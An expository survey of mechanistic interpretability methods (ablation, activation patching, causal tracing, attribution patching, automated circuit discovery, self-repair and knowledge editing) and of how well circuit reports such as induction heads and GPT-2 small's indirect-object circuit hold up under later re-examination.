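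To find out whether a network relies on a piece of information, researchers change an activation while the network is running and see how the output changes. Neural networks suit this kind of experiment unusually well. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers know every connection, can read every variable at once and can intervene as often as they like. None of this is true in most sciences. But there are a huge number of variables, and most have no obvious meaning.

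### Removing a component

The simplest intervention is ablation, which replaces a component's activation with zero (*zero ablation*), its average over a dataset (*mean ablation*), or its value on another input (*resample ablation*).

The choice of replacement value can change the result of an ablation. If a neuron's activation is always between 9 and 11, later layers may depend on a constant of about 10. Setting the neuron to zero removes that constant as well as the small variation that carries information about the input, so the model may break even if that information was irrelevant to the task. Mean ablation keeps the constant, but if another neuron is always at either 0 or 20, its mean of 10 is a value that later layers have never received. Resampling inserts a value that occurs on some real input, though the result depends on which input the researcher draws. McGrath and colleagues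 used 15 alternative prompts for each ablation because the results of single draws varied so much.

### Copying activations between prompts

Ablating a component removes all the information it carries. An activation on the prompt "The Colosseum is in" may reflect the landmark, the language and the fact that the sentence gives a location, and losing any of these could affect the answer. *Activation patching* isolates one of them by using a second prompt that differs only in that respect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) suggests "The Louvre is in" for studying the landmark and an Italian version of the sentence for studying the language.

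The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt ("The Colosseum is in") and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt ("The Louvre is in") and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its saved clean value and let the later layers continue from there.
4. Measure how far the output has moved back towards the clean answer.

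A common measure is the *logit difference*, here the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris". Suppose it is 3 on the clean run, −1 on the corrupted run and 1 after patching. The patch has restored

(1 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 2/4

or half of the effect. The same experiment looks different in other units. If "Rome" and "Paris" are the only possible answers, the probability of "Rome" is 95 per cent on the clean run, 27 per cent on the corrupted run and 73 per cent after patching, so the patch restores 68 per cent of the lost probability. If the researcher only counts right answers, it restores everything, because the model now prefers "Rome".

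Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, because components add to the residual stream and so contribute roughly additively to the logits. It can still mislead, since a patch that damages the model may lower the logit for "Paris" without raising the one for "Rome", which also improves the difference. They recommend checking the two logits separately and comparing several measures.

Patching can reveal only components that respond to the difference between the prompts. Components that detect a question about location respond the same way to the Colosseum and the Louvre prompts, so this experiment would miss them, however important they are. The experiment also shows where the network holds information about the landmark, but not what it computes from that information.

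### AND, OR and the direction of the patch

Researchers can also patch in the other direction, copying corrupted values into the clean run to see which ones break the answer. They can identify different components depending on the direction they use. For example, a component C might receive input from A and B, with both inputs on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run.

| Patch | If C needs both A and B (AND) | If C needs either one (OR) |
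|---|---|---|
| Copy clean A into the corrupted run | C stays off | C turns on |
| Copy corrupted A into the clean run | C turns off | C stays on |

In the AND arrangement, restoring A achieves nothing because B is still off, but corrupting A is enough to break the answer. In the OR arrangement, restoring A is enough, and corrupting it achieves nothing because B is still on. A researcher who patches one component at a time in only one direction will therefore miss A and B in one of these cases. (A figure caption in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* pairs the directions with AND and OR the other way round, but the table follows directly from the definitions.)

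Restoring a late component can also hide the role of earlier ones. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". Copying the neuron's clean activation into a run on random words restores the prediction completely, although the head is still corrupted. The neuron's clean activation was computed from the head's clean output, so it already includes the head's contribution.

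*Path patching* gives more detail by letting a patch affect only one chosen later component. Suppose that patching component A changes the output and that a later component, B, reads from A. The influence of A might pass entirely through B, or A might affect the output directly while B only strengthens the signal. An ordinary patch to A does not distinguish the two cases. If researchers patch only the direct path from A to the output, the output changes only in the second case.

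### Tracing a fact through noise

*Causal tracing* creates the corrupted run by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, so it needs no second prompt. Kevin Meng and colleagues used it in 2022 to look for the places where a model recalls facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, define the tracing effect of an activation v as

p(correct answer | noisy subject, v restored) − p(correct answer | noisy subject)

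In one example, a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the city of the Space Needle, and adding noise reduces this to 0.001. Researchers then restore the clean activations at one token and layer at a time. Restoring a single MLP layer usually has little effect, so they restore several adjacent layers at once, which makes the location less precise.

Meng and colleagues found the strongest effects in early-to-middle MLP layers at the subject's last token. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) found the same site in models that fill in masked words using the text on both sides. The effect was weaker and more spread out than in ordinary language models.

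One weakness of the method is that its results depend on the amount of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda, citing *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* by Zhang and Nanda (2024), report that a model can still recover the right answer with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer a second real prompt to noise, because the researcher can choose exactly what the prompt changes.

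### Estimating every patch at once

Each patch takes a separate run of the model. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 25 attention heads, so testing every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes a way to estimate all these effects from just two forward passes and one backward pass, the procedure that training uses to calculate gradients. For an activation a and an output measure m, the estimate is

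effect of patch ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∂m/∂a

The gradient ∂m/∂a is the rate at which m changes as a changes, measured on the corrupted run. A single backward pass gives this rate for every activation in the network. A backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so exact patching takes about 30,000 times as much computation as this method in this example. Nanda recommended using the method to find candidates and then testing them with exact patching.

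Attribution patching assumes that the gradient stays the same between the corrupted value and the clean one. Let m = max(0, a), with a = −1 on the corrupted run and 2 on the clean run. Patching in the clean value raises m by 2, but the gradient at −1 is zero, so the method predicts no effect. Attention causes a similar problem. When a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a small change in its query makes almost no difference, although a large change might redirect it. The 2024 paper AtP*, by János Kramár and colleagues, describes a variant that recalculates the attention shares exactly and approximates only the rest of the network. This reduced the number of important components the method missed. Nanda also found the approximation poor for large changes, such as replacing the whole residual stream at one position.

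*Integrated gradients* deals with flat regions by averaging the gradient over several points between the two runs. In the example, five evenly spaced points ending at the clean value are −0.4, 0.2, 0.8, 1.4 and 2. The gradient is 0 at the first point and 1 at the others, so its average is 0.8 and the estimate is 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, much closer to the real effect of 2.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, applied this idea to *edges*, the connections between components. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in component u's output by the gradient of the loss L at the input of component v. Their version, EAP-IG, uses an average gradient:

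score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′))

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, z and z′ are the prompts' token embeddings, and k runs from 1 to m, the number of steps. Hanna and colleagues used five steps. Because the method blends the embeddings, it can use the same set of runs for every layer. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, also includes a version that blends activations instead, which requires separate runs for each layer.

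Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the remaining error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch, rather than from the component's own nonlinearity. The whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times the component's, and the two were almost uncorrelated. They therefore add a second-order term, ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in activation and H describes how the gradient changes. If this term is about as large as the original estimate, they flag the estimate as unreliable. Applying the correction in five smaller steps reduced the error by up to 82 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B. The smaller steps matter in flat regions. In the max(0, a) example, the gradient and curvature are both zero at −1, so a single corrected step would still predict no effect.

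*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) runs exact patches on a small sample, uses them to find how the estimates tend to err, and adjusts the remaining estimates accordingly. The paper cautions that accurate scores for individual components do not guarantee a faithful circuit, because patching many components together can have effects that no single patch reveals.

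### Automated circuit discovery and faithfulness

To find a whole circuit, researchers have to decide which of a model's connections to keep. GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers, has 32,491 edges between its attention heads, MLP layers, input and output. Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated the search in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Their algorithm, ACDC, works backwards from the output:

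1. Start with the full network and a threshold τ.
2. Take the output node and replace the signal along one of its incoming edges with its value from a corrupted prompt.
3. If this moves the model's output further from the original by less than τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise, keep it.
4. After testing all the node's incoming edges, move to the next node back and repeat until reaching the input.

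The remaining edges form the circuit. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit that usually reproduces the behaviour less well.

Because ACDC deletes edges as it goes, the order in which it tests them can affect the result. If A and B are in an OR arrangement, deleting the edge from A has no effect, so ACDC removes it. B is now essential, so ACDC keeps its edge. If it had tested B first, it would have kept the edge from A instead. Either circuit works, but it includes only one of the network's two routes to the answer.

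A standard way to judge the result is *faithfulness*. Researchers run the model on clean prompts but give every edge outside the circuit its value from a corrupted prompt. Hanna and colleagues define the score as

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

where m is the performance of the circuit and b and b′ are the performance of the full model on clean and corrupted prompts. In the Colosseum example, b = 3 and b′ = −1, so a circuit with a logit difference of 2.4 has a faithfulness of 3.4/4 = 0.85. Hanna and colleagues aimed for at least this score with 1 to 2 per cent of the model's edges.

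Researchers had previously compared methods by how well their circuits overlapped with circuits worked out by hand. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, reported that EAP did better than all earlier automated methods, including ACDC, with only two forward passes and one backward pass. But when Hanna and colleagues measured faithfulness on six simple tasks in GPT-2 small, some of EAP's circuits did badly. On subject-verb agreement ("the keys on the cabinet *are*"), its circuits did not work at all until they had 1,000 edges. Unlike EAP, the other methods all gave a high score to the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP layer, which turned out to be essential.

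EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on every task, although its estimates of individual effects were not consistently more accurate. It was better at identifying the few dozen most important edges, which matter most for a small circuit. On one of the most studied tasks, working out which of two people is receiving something, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits based on exact patching quickly passed 0.8.

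A circuit can score near 1 and still be incomplete, because some components reduce the logit difference. If some of a model's components add 5 to the logit difference and others subtract 2, the total is 3. A circuit with components that add 3, and none of those that subtract, would match that total exactly while leaving out much of the mechanism.

One remedy is to compare the model's whole output distribution with the circuit's using KL divergence, which penalises any departure from the original. Plain EAP can't use this measure because it calculates gradients on the clean run, where the divergence is at its minimum of zero. The gradient there is also zero, so every edge would score zero. EAP-IG avoids this because its blended prompts produce different outputs. All these methods still need a matching corrupted prompt, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out, and for many model behaviours no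 such prompt is obvious.

### Testing for the variables of an algorithm

ACDC finds components that matter but does not identify what they compute. *Causal abstraction*, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2021, starts from a proposed algorithm and tests whether parts of the network play the roles of that algorithm's variables.

An *interchange intervention* is activation patching with a specific prediction attached. For example, a researcher suspects that a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z, first computes s = x + y, stores s in a particular activation, and then adds z. The network outputs 6 on the input 1, 2, 3 and 15 on 4, 5, 6. The researcher reruns the first input but replaces the suspected activation with its value from the second run, where s = 9. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now output 9 + 3 = 12. The test is demanding because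 neither original run outputs 12. Researchers repeat it on many pairs of inputs and count how often the network's output matches the algorithm's.

A network may not store s in a single neuron, though. *Distributed alignment search*, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks for a direction, or a subspace of several directions, that plays the role of the variable. For a single direction u of length 1, the intervention is

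h_new = h_base + (u·h_source − u·h_base) u

where h_base and h_source are a layer's activations on the two inputs. If u = (0.6, 0.8), h_base = (1, 2) and h_source = (3, 4), the values along u are 2.2 and 5. The new activation is (1, 2) + 2.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.68, 4.24). Its value along u is now 5, as in the source, and everything at right angles to u is unchanged. Training then adjusts u, leaving the network's own weights alone, until the swaps produce the algorithm's answers as often as possible.

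Searching for a direction u finds variables spread across many neurons, but it also makes the test easier to pass. The search selects u because swapping activations along it gives the desired output, and u may control the output through a route the network does not normally use.

### Later components that compensate

Some networks partly compensate for an ablation. McGrath and colleagues found this by comparing two measures of a layer's importance in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. The *direct effect* is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the predicted token. The *total effect* is how much that logit falls when researchers ablate the layer and let later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although McGrath and colleagues had expected it to be at least as large, since an ablation should also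 disrupt the later layers that depend on the missing output.

In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention heads in layer 18, and those in layer 20 contributed more than before. They named this the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grew new heads. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, lowered it less after the ablation. At middle layers, the two responses together made up for about 70 per cent of the loss. The model had been trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training and that had earlier been suggested as the reason models learn to compensate.

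Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same behaviour for single attention heads, in several model families and on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as *self-repair*. The amount of self-repair varied widely between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's direct contribution.

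They attributed perhaps 30 per cent of the compensation to normalisation, which divides the final residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller. If its size falls from 10 to 9, normalisation leaves everything that remains 11 per cent larger than before. Zero ablation can exaggerate this effect, so some of the apparent compensation depends on which replacement value the experimenter chooses.

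Self-repair is a serious problem for methods that rank components by ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating the three main heads in a GPT-2 small circuit that chooses between two names lowers the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57. This small drop understates the heads' importance because eight backup heads, which look unimportant in the intact model, compensate for them.

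Gong and colleagues find backup heads by measuring each head's effect before and after removing the main heads, and looking for the largest increase. Their method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance and 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not reveal the backups, so the increase was not just a response to any disturbance. The method only works if researchers already know which heads are the main ones.

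### Ablation as a dose

In October 2026, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* by Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu offered a different explanation, in which nothing switches on after an ablation. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether a statement is true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the preference for the right verdict. Other units normally counteract these neurons. When researchers remove the main signal, this counteraction weakens too, which looks like repair.

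Ahmad and colleagues tested this by changing the main signal gradually. They pair each statement with a version whose truth value is reversed, and describe any replacement value v by its *dose*:

λ = 2(midpoint − v) / (reversed value − original value)

The original statement's activation has a dose of 1, the reversed statement's activation has a dose of −1, and the midpoint between their activations has a dose of 0. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Zero ablation on the true statement then has a dose of 2(3 − 0)/(2 − 4) = −3. This pushes the neuron well past its value on the false statement, rather than just removing the signal for "true". Setting the neuron to zero would be a different dose for another pair of statements. Mean ablation is close to neutral on average, but it can be an extreme dose when a pair's two activations are close together.

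If backup units switched on only after a failure, their contribution should stay flat and then rise at some dose. Between doses of −1 and 1, it instead changed roughly in a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

The main neurons could influence 81 units, of which 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of those 68, meaning that these units worked against the main signal. Lines fitted to the results at three doses also predicted the results at two other doses fairly well.

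The backups that Gong and colleagues found may fit this account. A unit with own = 0.5 and γ = −0.5 contributes nothing at the normal dose of 1, 0.5 at a dose of 0 and 1 at a dose of −1. In an ordinary ablation experiment it would look like a dormant backup, even though its response to the main signal never changed. Ahmad and colleagues could test ten heads in the name circuit that Gong and colleagues studied. Seven of them followed the straight-line rule, all with negative slopes.

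Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation, and this evidence is too narrow to prove them wrong. Apart from the name circuit, Ahmad and colleagues tested only one task, for which they chose units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth. The relationship also stops being linear beyond a dose of −1, where some zero ablations fall.

Copying values between real prompts reduces the problem of abnormal inputs but does not remove it. The network has computed each inserted value, but the patch puts it beside activations from a different prompt, in a combination that may never occur naturally.

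### Locating a fact and editing it

If researchers know which layer stores a fact, they should be able to change the fact by editing that layer. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose where to apply their editing method, ROME, which rewrites a weight matrix in one MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer, such as a different city for a landmark. The method worked well, which seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where the facts were stored.

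For each of 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, Hase and colleagues compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit there. At layer 6, ROME's usual target, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

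Editing the usual layers changed many facts that seemed to be stored elsewhere. The editing method ROME had an average score above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last. Hase and colleagues then made the editing task more like causal tracing by adding noise to the subject and using the correct answer as the target. Tracing results were now somewhat related to editing success, but always choosing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

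One plausible reason is that tracing measures where existing information passes through the network, whereas an edit adds a new signal. This signal can outweigh the old one from many places because every layer adds to the same residual stream. The result therefore shows that a successful edit cannot confirm where the model recalls a fact, but not that causal tracing is wrong about the location.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* by Wang and Veitch (2025) makes the same point about probes. They repeated an experiment that made a language model more truthful by adding vectors to 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, chosen because probes on them best distinguished true answers from false ones. The same procedure worked much worse on random heads, but the comparison favoured the chosen heads because the vectors came from the same activation statistics as the probes. When Wang and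 Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set, random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as retraining the model without restricting the edit to particular heads. Editing a single head was enough for five of the 24 they picked at random, and none of those five had high probe accuracy.

Tracing a fact to a single layer can also give unstable results. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) located the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on how the prompt was worded. These are only a few examples, but they leave it unclear which layer to edit to change the fact under every wording. Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by testing edits at different depths. The best layers overlapped with those that causal tracing identified but did not match them exactly.

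## Circuit reports from language models

Circuit reports are detailed accounts, based on patching and ablation, of how a language model performs one task. They resemble medical case reports, in which a doctor describes one patient closely and others later find out how far the description applies to other patients. The best-known circuit reports date from 2022 and 2023, so other researchers have had time to re-examine them.

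### Induction heads

The induction heads that Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer models help a model to continue a sequence it has already seen. The first paragraph of *Harry Potter* mentions "The Dursleys" several times, and the model splits the name into "D", "urs" and "leys". When "urs" appears again, two attention heads in different layers predict "leys":

1. At the first mention, a head in an earlier layer copies information from each token to the next one. The position of "leys" now records that "urs" came before it.
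2. At the second "urs", the induction head looks for a position whose record matches the current token. It finds the earlier "leys".
3. The induction head copies what it finds there, which raises the logit for "leys".

The rule works for any tokens, even in a random sequence, so *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and make that token more likely. Heads can meet this definition in more than one way. GPT-2 showed signs of a second mechanism, in which the earlier head passes on the position of the previous "urs" and the induction head attends to the next position.

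Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most *in-context learning*, a model's ability to predict later tokens better because of what it has already read. They measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. A 0.4 drop in loss means the model gives the right token about 1.5 times the probability. Induction heads appeared in the same period, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. One-layer models, which cannot form them, improved very little on this measure.

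To test whether the timing was a coincidence, the team changed the architecture so that each head could compare the current token with a mixture of an earlier token and the one before it. This let a single layer form an induction head. One-layer models gained in-context learning, and deeper models gained it sooner. Ablating the induction heads gave the strongest evidence, since it removed almost all in-context learning in small models without MLP layers.

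Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that the case is weaker for large models. They had no ablations for their full-scale models and only about 15 snapshots of each from training, so changes that happened at different times could appear simultaneous. Perhaps models learn at this point to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms together. The team found heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that copied random tokens and also did something more abstract. One matched words across English, French and German, and another picked out earlier examples of the same category. These examples make the broader claim plausible, but they cannot show how much in-context learning such heads account for.

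*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports ablations in models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Without their induction heads, the two smaller models predicted artificial sequences no better than chance. The largest did much worse but still beat chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect on any of the models. These results add causal evidence from larger models with MLP layers, though predicting artificial sequences may depend on induction heads more than predicting ordinary text does.

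Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied why training produces induction heads. They proved that training a simplified transformer on a minimal task moves its weights within only 19 dimensions, and found that three of these account for the induction head. The time the head takes to appear grows with the square of the context length.

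### Who gets the drink

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The prompts were generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3 per cent of the time, and the difference averaged 3.56 across all prompts.

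A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the output and identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads that together do something similar. They sorted these heads into seven groups.

| Group | Where it acts | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | "went" | The preceding token was "John" |
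| Duplicate-token heads | Second "John" | This name appeared before, and where |
| Induction heads | Second "John" | Much the same signal, found by way of "went" |
| S-inhibition heads | Final "to" | A signal to avoid "John" |
| Name movers | Final "to" | A higher logit for "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | Final "to" | A lower logit for "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | Final "to" | A higher logit for "Mary", mainly after the name movers are gone |

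The S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) pass on both the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence. Wang and colleagues separated these signals with prompts that reversed one and kept the other, and found that position mattered more. The induction heads therefore have an unexpected role, supplying a pointer to "John" instead of predicting the next word. Gong and colleagues later used the backup heads to study self-repair.

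The explanation also led to a successful prediction. If the model identifies the subject by detecting a repeated name, repeating the other name should cause errors. The team therefore added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift. On these prompts, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23 per cent of the time. When the extra sentence repeated the subject instead, the error rate was 0.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

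### Faithful, complete and minimal

Wang and colleagues also proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. In their notation, F(C) is the average logit difference when circuit C works normally and every other attention head is set to its average activation on prompts with three unrelated names. M is the whole model, and K is any set of heads removed from the circuit.

*Faithfulness* requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the original 3.56.

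*Completeness* requires |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| to be small for every subset K of the circuit, where F measures task performance, C is the circuit and M is the full model. ACDC can return a circuit that includes only one of two interchangeable routes. Such a circuit may still be faithful, but it is incomplete, because if researchers remove that route from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model still works.

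*Minimality* requires that for every head v in the circuit C, there is some set K of other heads in C such that removing v along with K changes F substantially compared with removing K alone, as measured by |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)|.

Every head passed the minimality test, but the smallest effects were only about 1 per cent of the original logit difference. In the completeness test, the gaps were small when the team removed random heads or whole groups, but a search for the worst case found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, almost as large as the effect the circuit was supposed to explain. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and the team could not say what most of them had in common.

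A simpler circuit, without the backup and negative heads, had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1. It matched the model's average more closely than the full circuit did, so it would have ranked higher on faithfulness alone, even though it left out heads known to affect the answer.

The circuit also leaves out the MLP layers, which kept working normally in these tests. Removing every MLP layer after the first made the model unable to do the task. The circuit does not explain why the model predicts a name at all, because the average activations came from sentences with the same grammar and so preserved whatever leads to that prediction.

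MLP layers play a larger role in the greater-than circuit, which Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) described in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 32. Its final MLP layers raise the probability of later years. The team also found related tasks that activate the same circuit.

### An 87 per cent that depends on the test

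Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven well-known studies and found that no two had used the same ablation method. They then retested the indirect-object circuit with several reasonable methods, varying whether they ablated whole heads or only the connections between them, whether they used average or resampled activations, and whether they treated each token position separately. Some combinations gave faithfulness scores above 100 per cent and others below zero. The version closest to the original hypothesis, which tested specific connections at specific positions, had a median score well over 100 per cent.

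The score even depends on whether researchers average the logit differences before calculating a percentage or calculate a percentage for each prompt and then average. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 0.3. Averaging first gives 3.3/4.1, or about 80 per cent. Averaging the percentages gives (75 + 300)/2, or about 188 per cent. Wang and colleagues had averaged first. Miller and colleagues also found that scores for single prompts varied enormously, so a good average partly reflected high and low scores cancelling out.

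The 26 heads may still be the right ones, but 87 per cent is not a fixed property of the circuit, and scores from different papers are hard to compare. Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Someone who wants the circuit to include the decision to output a name should use zero ablation, while replacing activations with their averages treats that decision as given.

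In tiny transformers compiled from known programs, three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to miss part of the correct circuit. But the reference circuit assumed zero ablation, while the methods used resampling. When the reference circuit matched the type of ablation used and all three methods ablated connections, each method recovered the circuit perfectly.

### The model's mistakes

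A circuit that explains what a model does should make the same mistakes as the model. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 indirect-object prompts and found 884 errors. The published circuit agreed with the model on 99.5 per cent of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2 per cent of those it got wrong. There were only two names to choose from, so the circuit gave the right answer on the rest of the errors, which makes it a better description of how to do the task than of GPT-2.

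Circuits found by automatic methods had the same problem, reproducing only 11 to 42 per cent of the model's errors under the same kind of ablation, although the methods aimed to match the model's whole output distribution. Errors occurred on less than 1 per cent of the prompts, so failing to reproduce them would barely change an overall average.

Zhang and colleagues then searched for the missing parts. Restoring 63 further combinations of head and position raised agreement on errors from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent on new prompts, while agreement on correct answers fell by 0.4 points. Random additions with a similar structure raised agreement on errors to 41 per cent at most.

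Some of the restored heads carry information about the object. When the researchers replaced the information these heads had read with information about a snack, the expanded circuit switched to the right name on 107 of the 137 errors it had newly reproduced. Whether John is giving away a bone or a snack sometimes affects GPT-2's answer, though it would make no difference to the simple method of discarding the repeated name.

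### Changed prompts

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether circuits still work when the prompts change. They wrote several versions of four tasks, changing the grammar, complexity or subject matter. They found a circuit for each version in up to three models, then tested it on the other versions. Of 136 pairs of versions, 43 had circuits that worked in both directions, 86 in only one direction and 7 in neither. For the indirect-object task, the counts were 3, 14 and 4, and none of the seven pairs in GPT-2 small worked in both directions.

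A faithful circuit can also combine separate mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on a task that involves identifying which object is in which box, and the circuit for the box task scored 0.12 on addition. But when Rai and colleagues mixed the two kinds of prompt and looked for a single circuit, the one they found scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. A high score on a varied set of prompts therefore does not show that the model handles them all in the same way.

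The original indirect-object prompts mixed two name orders, with the recipient first in half of them ("Mary and John … John gave") and second in the other half ("John and Mary … John gave"). In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt, and GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two clusters according to this order.

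One of the name movers appears in both clusters but receives different signals. When the recipient's name comes second, four earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair. When the recipient's name comes first, the model relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and about 63 per cent of the signals in GPT-2 small had a description that passed a statistical check. In Pythia-160M, another small model, circuits grouped by the wording of the sentence instead.

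### Two circuits for one task

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) challenges a more basic assumption, that each task has a single circuit. The researchers searched GPT-2 small for one subgraph that solved the indirect-object task, then for another that avoided the first one's connections. Both got every prompt right with everything else set to zero. Each had more than 1,100 connections, but they shared only 96, or 4.1 per cent of the combined total. Twenty such searches produced subgraphs with just 11 connections in common. The researchers concluded that circuits are meaningful but not unique, so nobody should claim to have found *the* mechanism for a task.

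This is a good reason to distrust any circuit that has only been shown to do the task, but it is weaker evidence that the intact model uses all these routes. The smallest subgraph chooses the right name 86.7 per cent of the time. It has three connections, which run from the input through the first MLP layer and a single attention head to the output. However, Wang and colleagues had classified that head as a negative name mover, which lowers the logit of names it attends to.

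The subgraph probably works by counting. With its other inputs cut off, the head should spread its attention evenly over the sentence, and so suppress the repeated name more than the name that appears once. This gives the right answer, but by a different method from the one Wang and colleagues found in the working model.

A stricter objective makes the results more consistent. With another search method, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6 per cent when the objective was to get the task right and by 34 per cent when it was to match the model's whole output distribution. Chen and colleagues suspect that the extra shared connections serve other parts of the output rather than the task. Even so, many different subgraphs can pass a test that checks only for the right name.

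### Larger models and longer training

Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium and found that some of the heads with a direct effect on the output did not attend to either name. Schiffman (2026) says in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* that methods for tracing circuits head by head have not carried over to larger models. Schiffman instead looked for small subspaces of the activations at the repeated name and the last token, in six models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters.

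In every model, keeping only subspaces with 16 to 143 dimensions in total preserved the right choice. Reversing the activations at either place switched the answer, and removing both subspaces brought performance close to chance. A linear map fitted in one model to predict the second subspace from the first also worked fairly well in other models, predicting 60 per cent of the response to a swap on average, compared with 77 per cent for a model's own map.

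This suggests that models of very different sizes send similar information from the repeated name to the end of the sentence. The claim is less detailed than the original circuit because it leaves out which heads write the information and how they obtain it.

Longer training can change a mechanism even when behaviour stays the same. Schiffman trained small transformers on modular addition, then continued training with weight decay for ten times as long after they had learned the task. The subspace that carried the computation grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions. The number of dimensions needed to do the task stayed about the same, but many more had to be removed to stop it. An account of the early mechanism could therefore remain faithful while becoming less complete. Schiffman did not run this experiment on language models, so it is unclear how much their circuits change in this way.

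### How far one case goes

The indirect-object report supports the claim that 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small carry most of the preference for one name over the other on prompts from 15 templates, and that the model makes the choice by detecting repetition. The evidence comes from several kinds of intervention and a successful prediction. The report does not establish how language models in general identify a recipient, or account for everything that affects GPT-2 small's choice. Most circuit reports support claims of similar scope, about one model, one task and one family of prompts.

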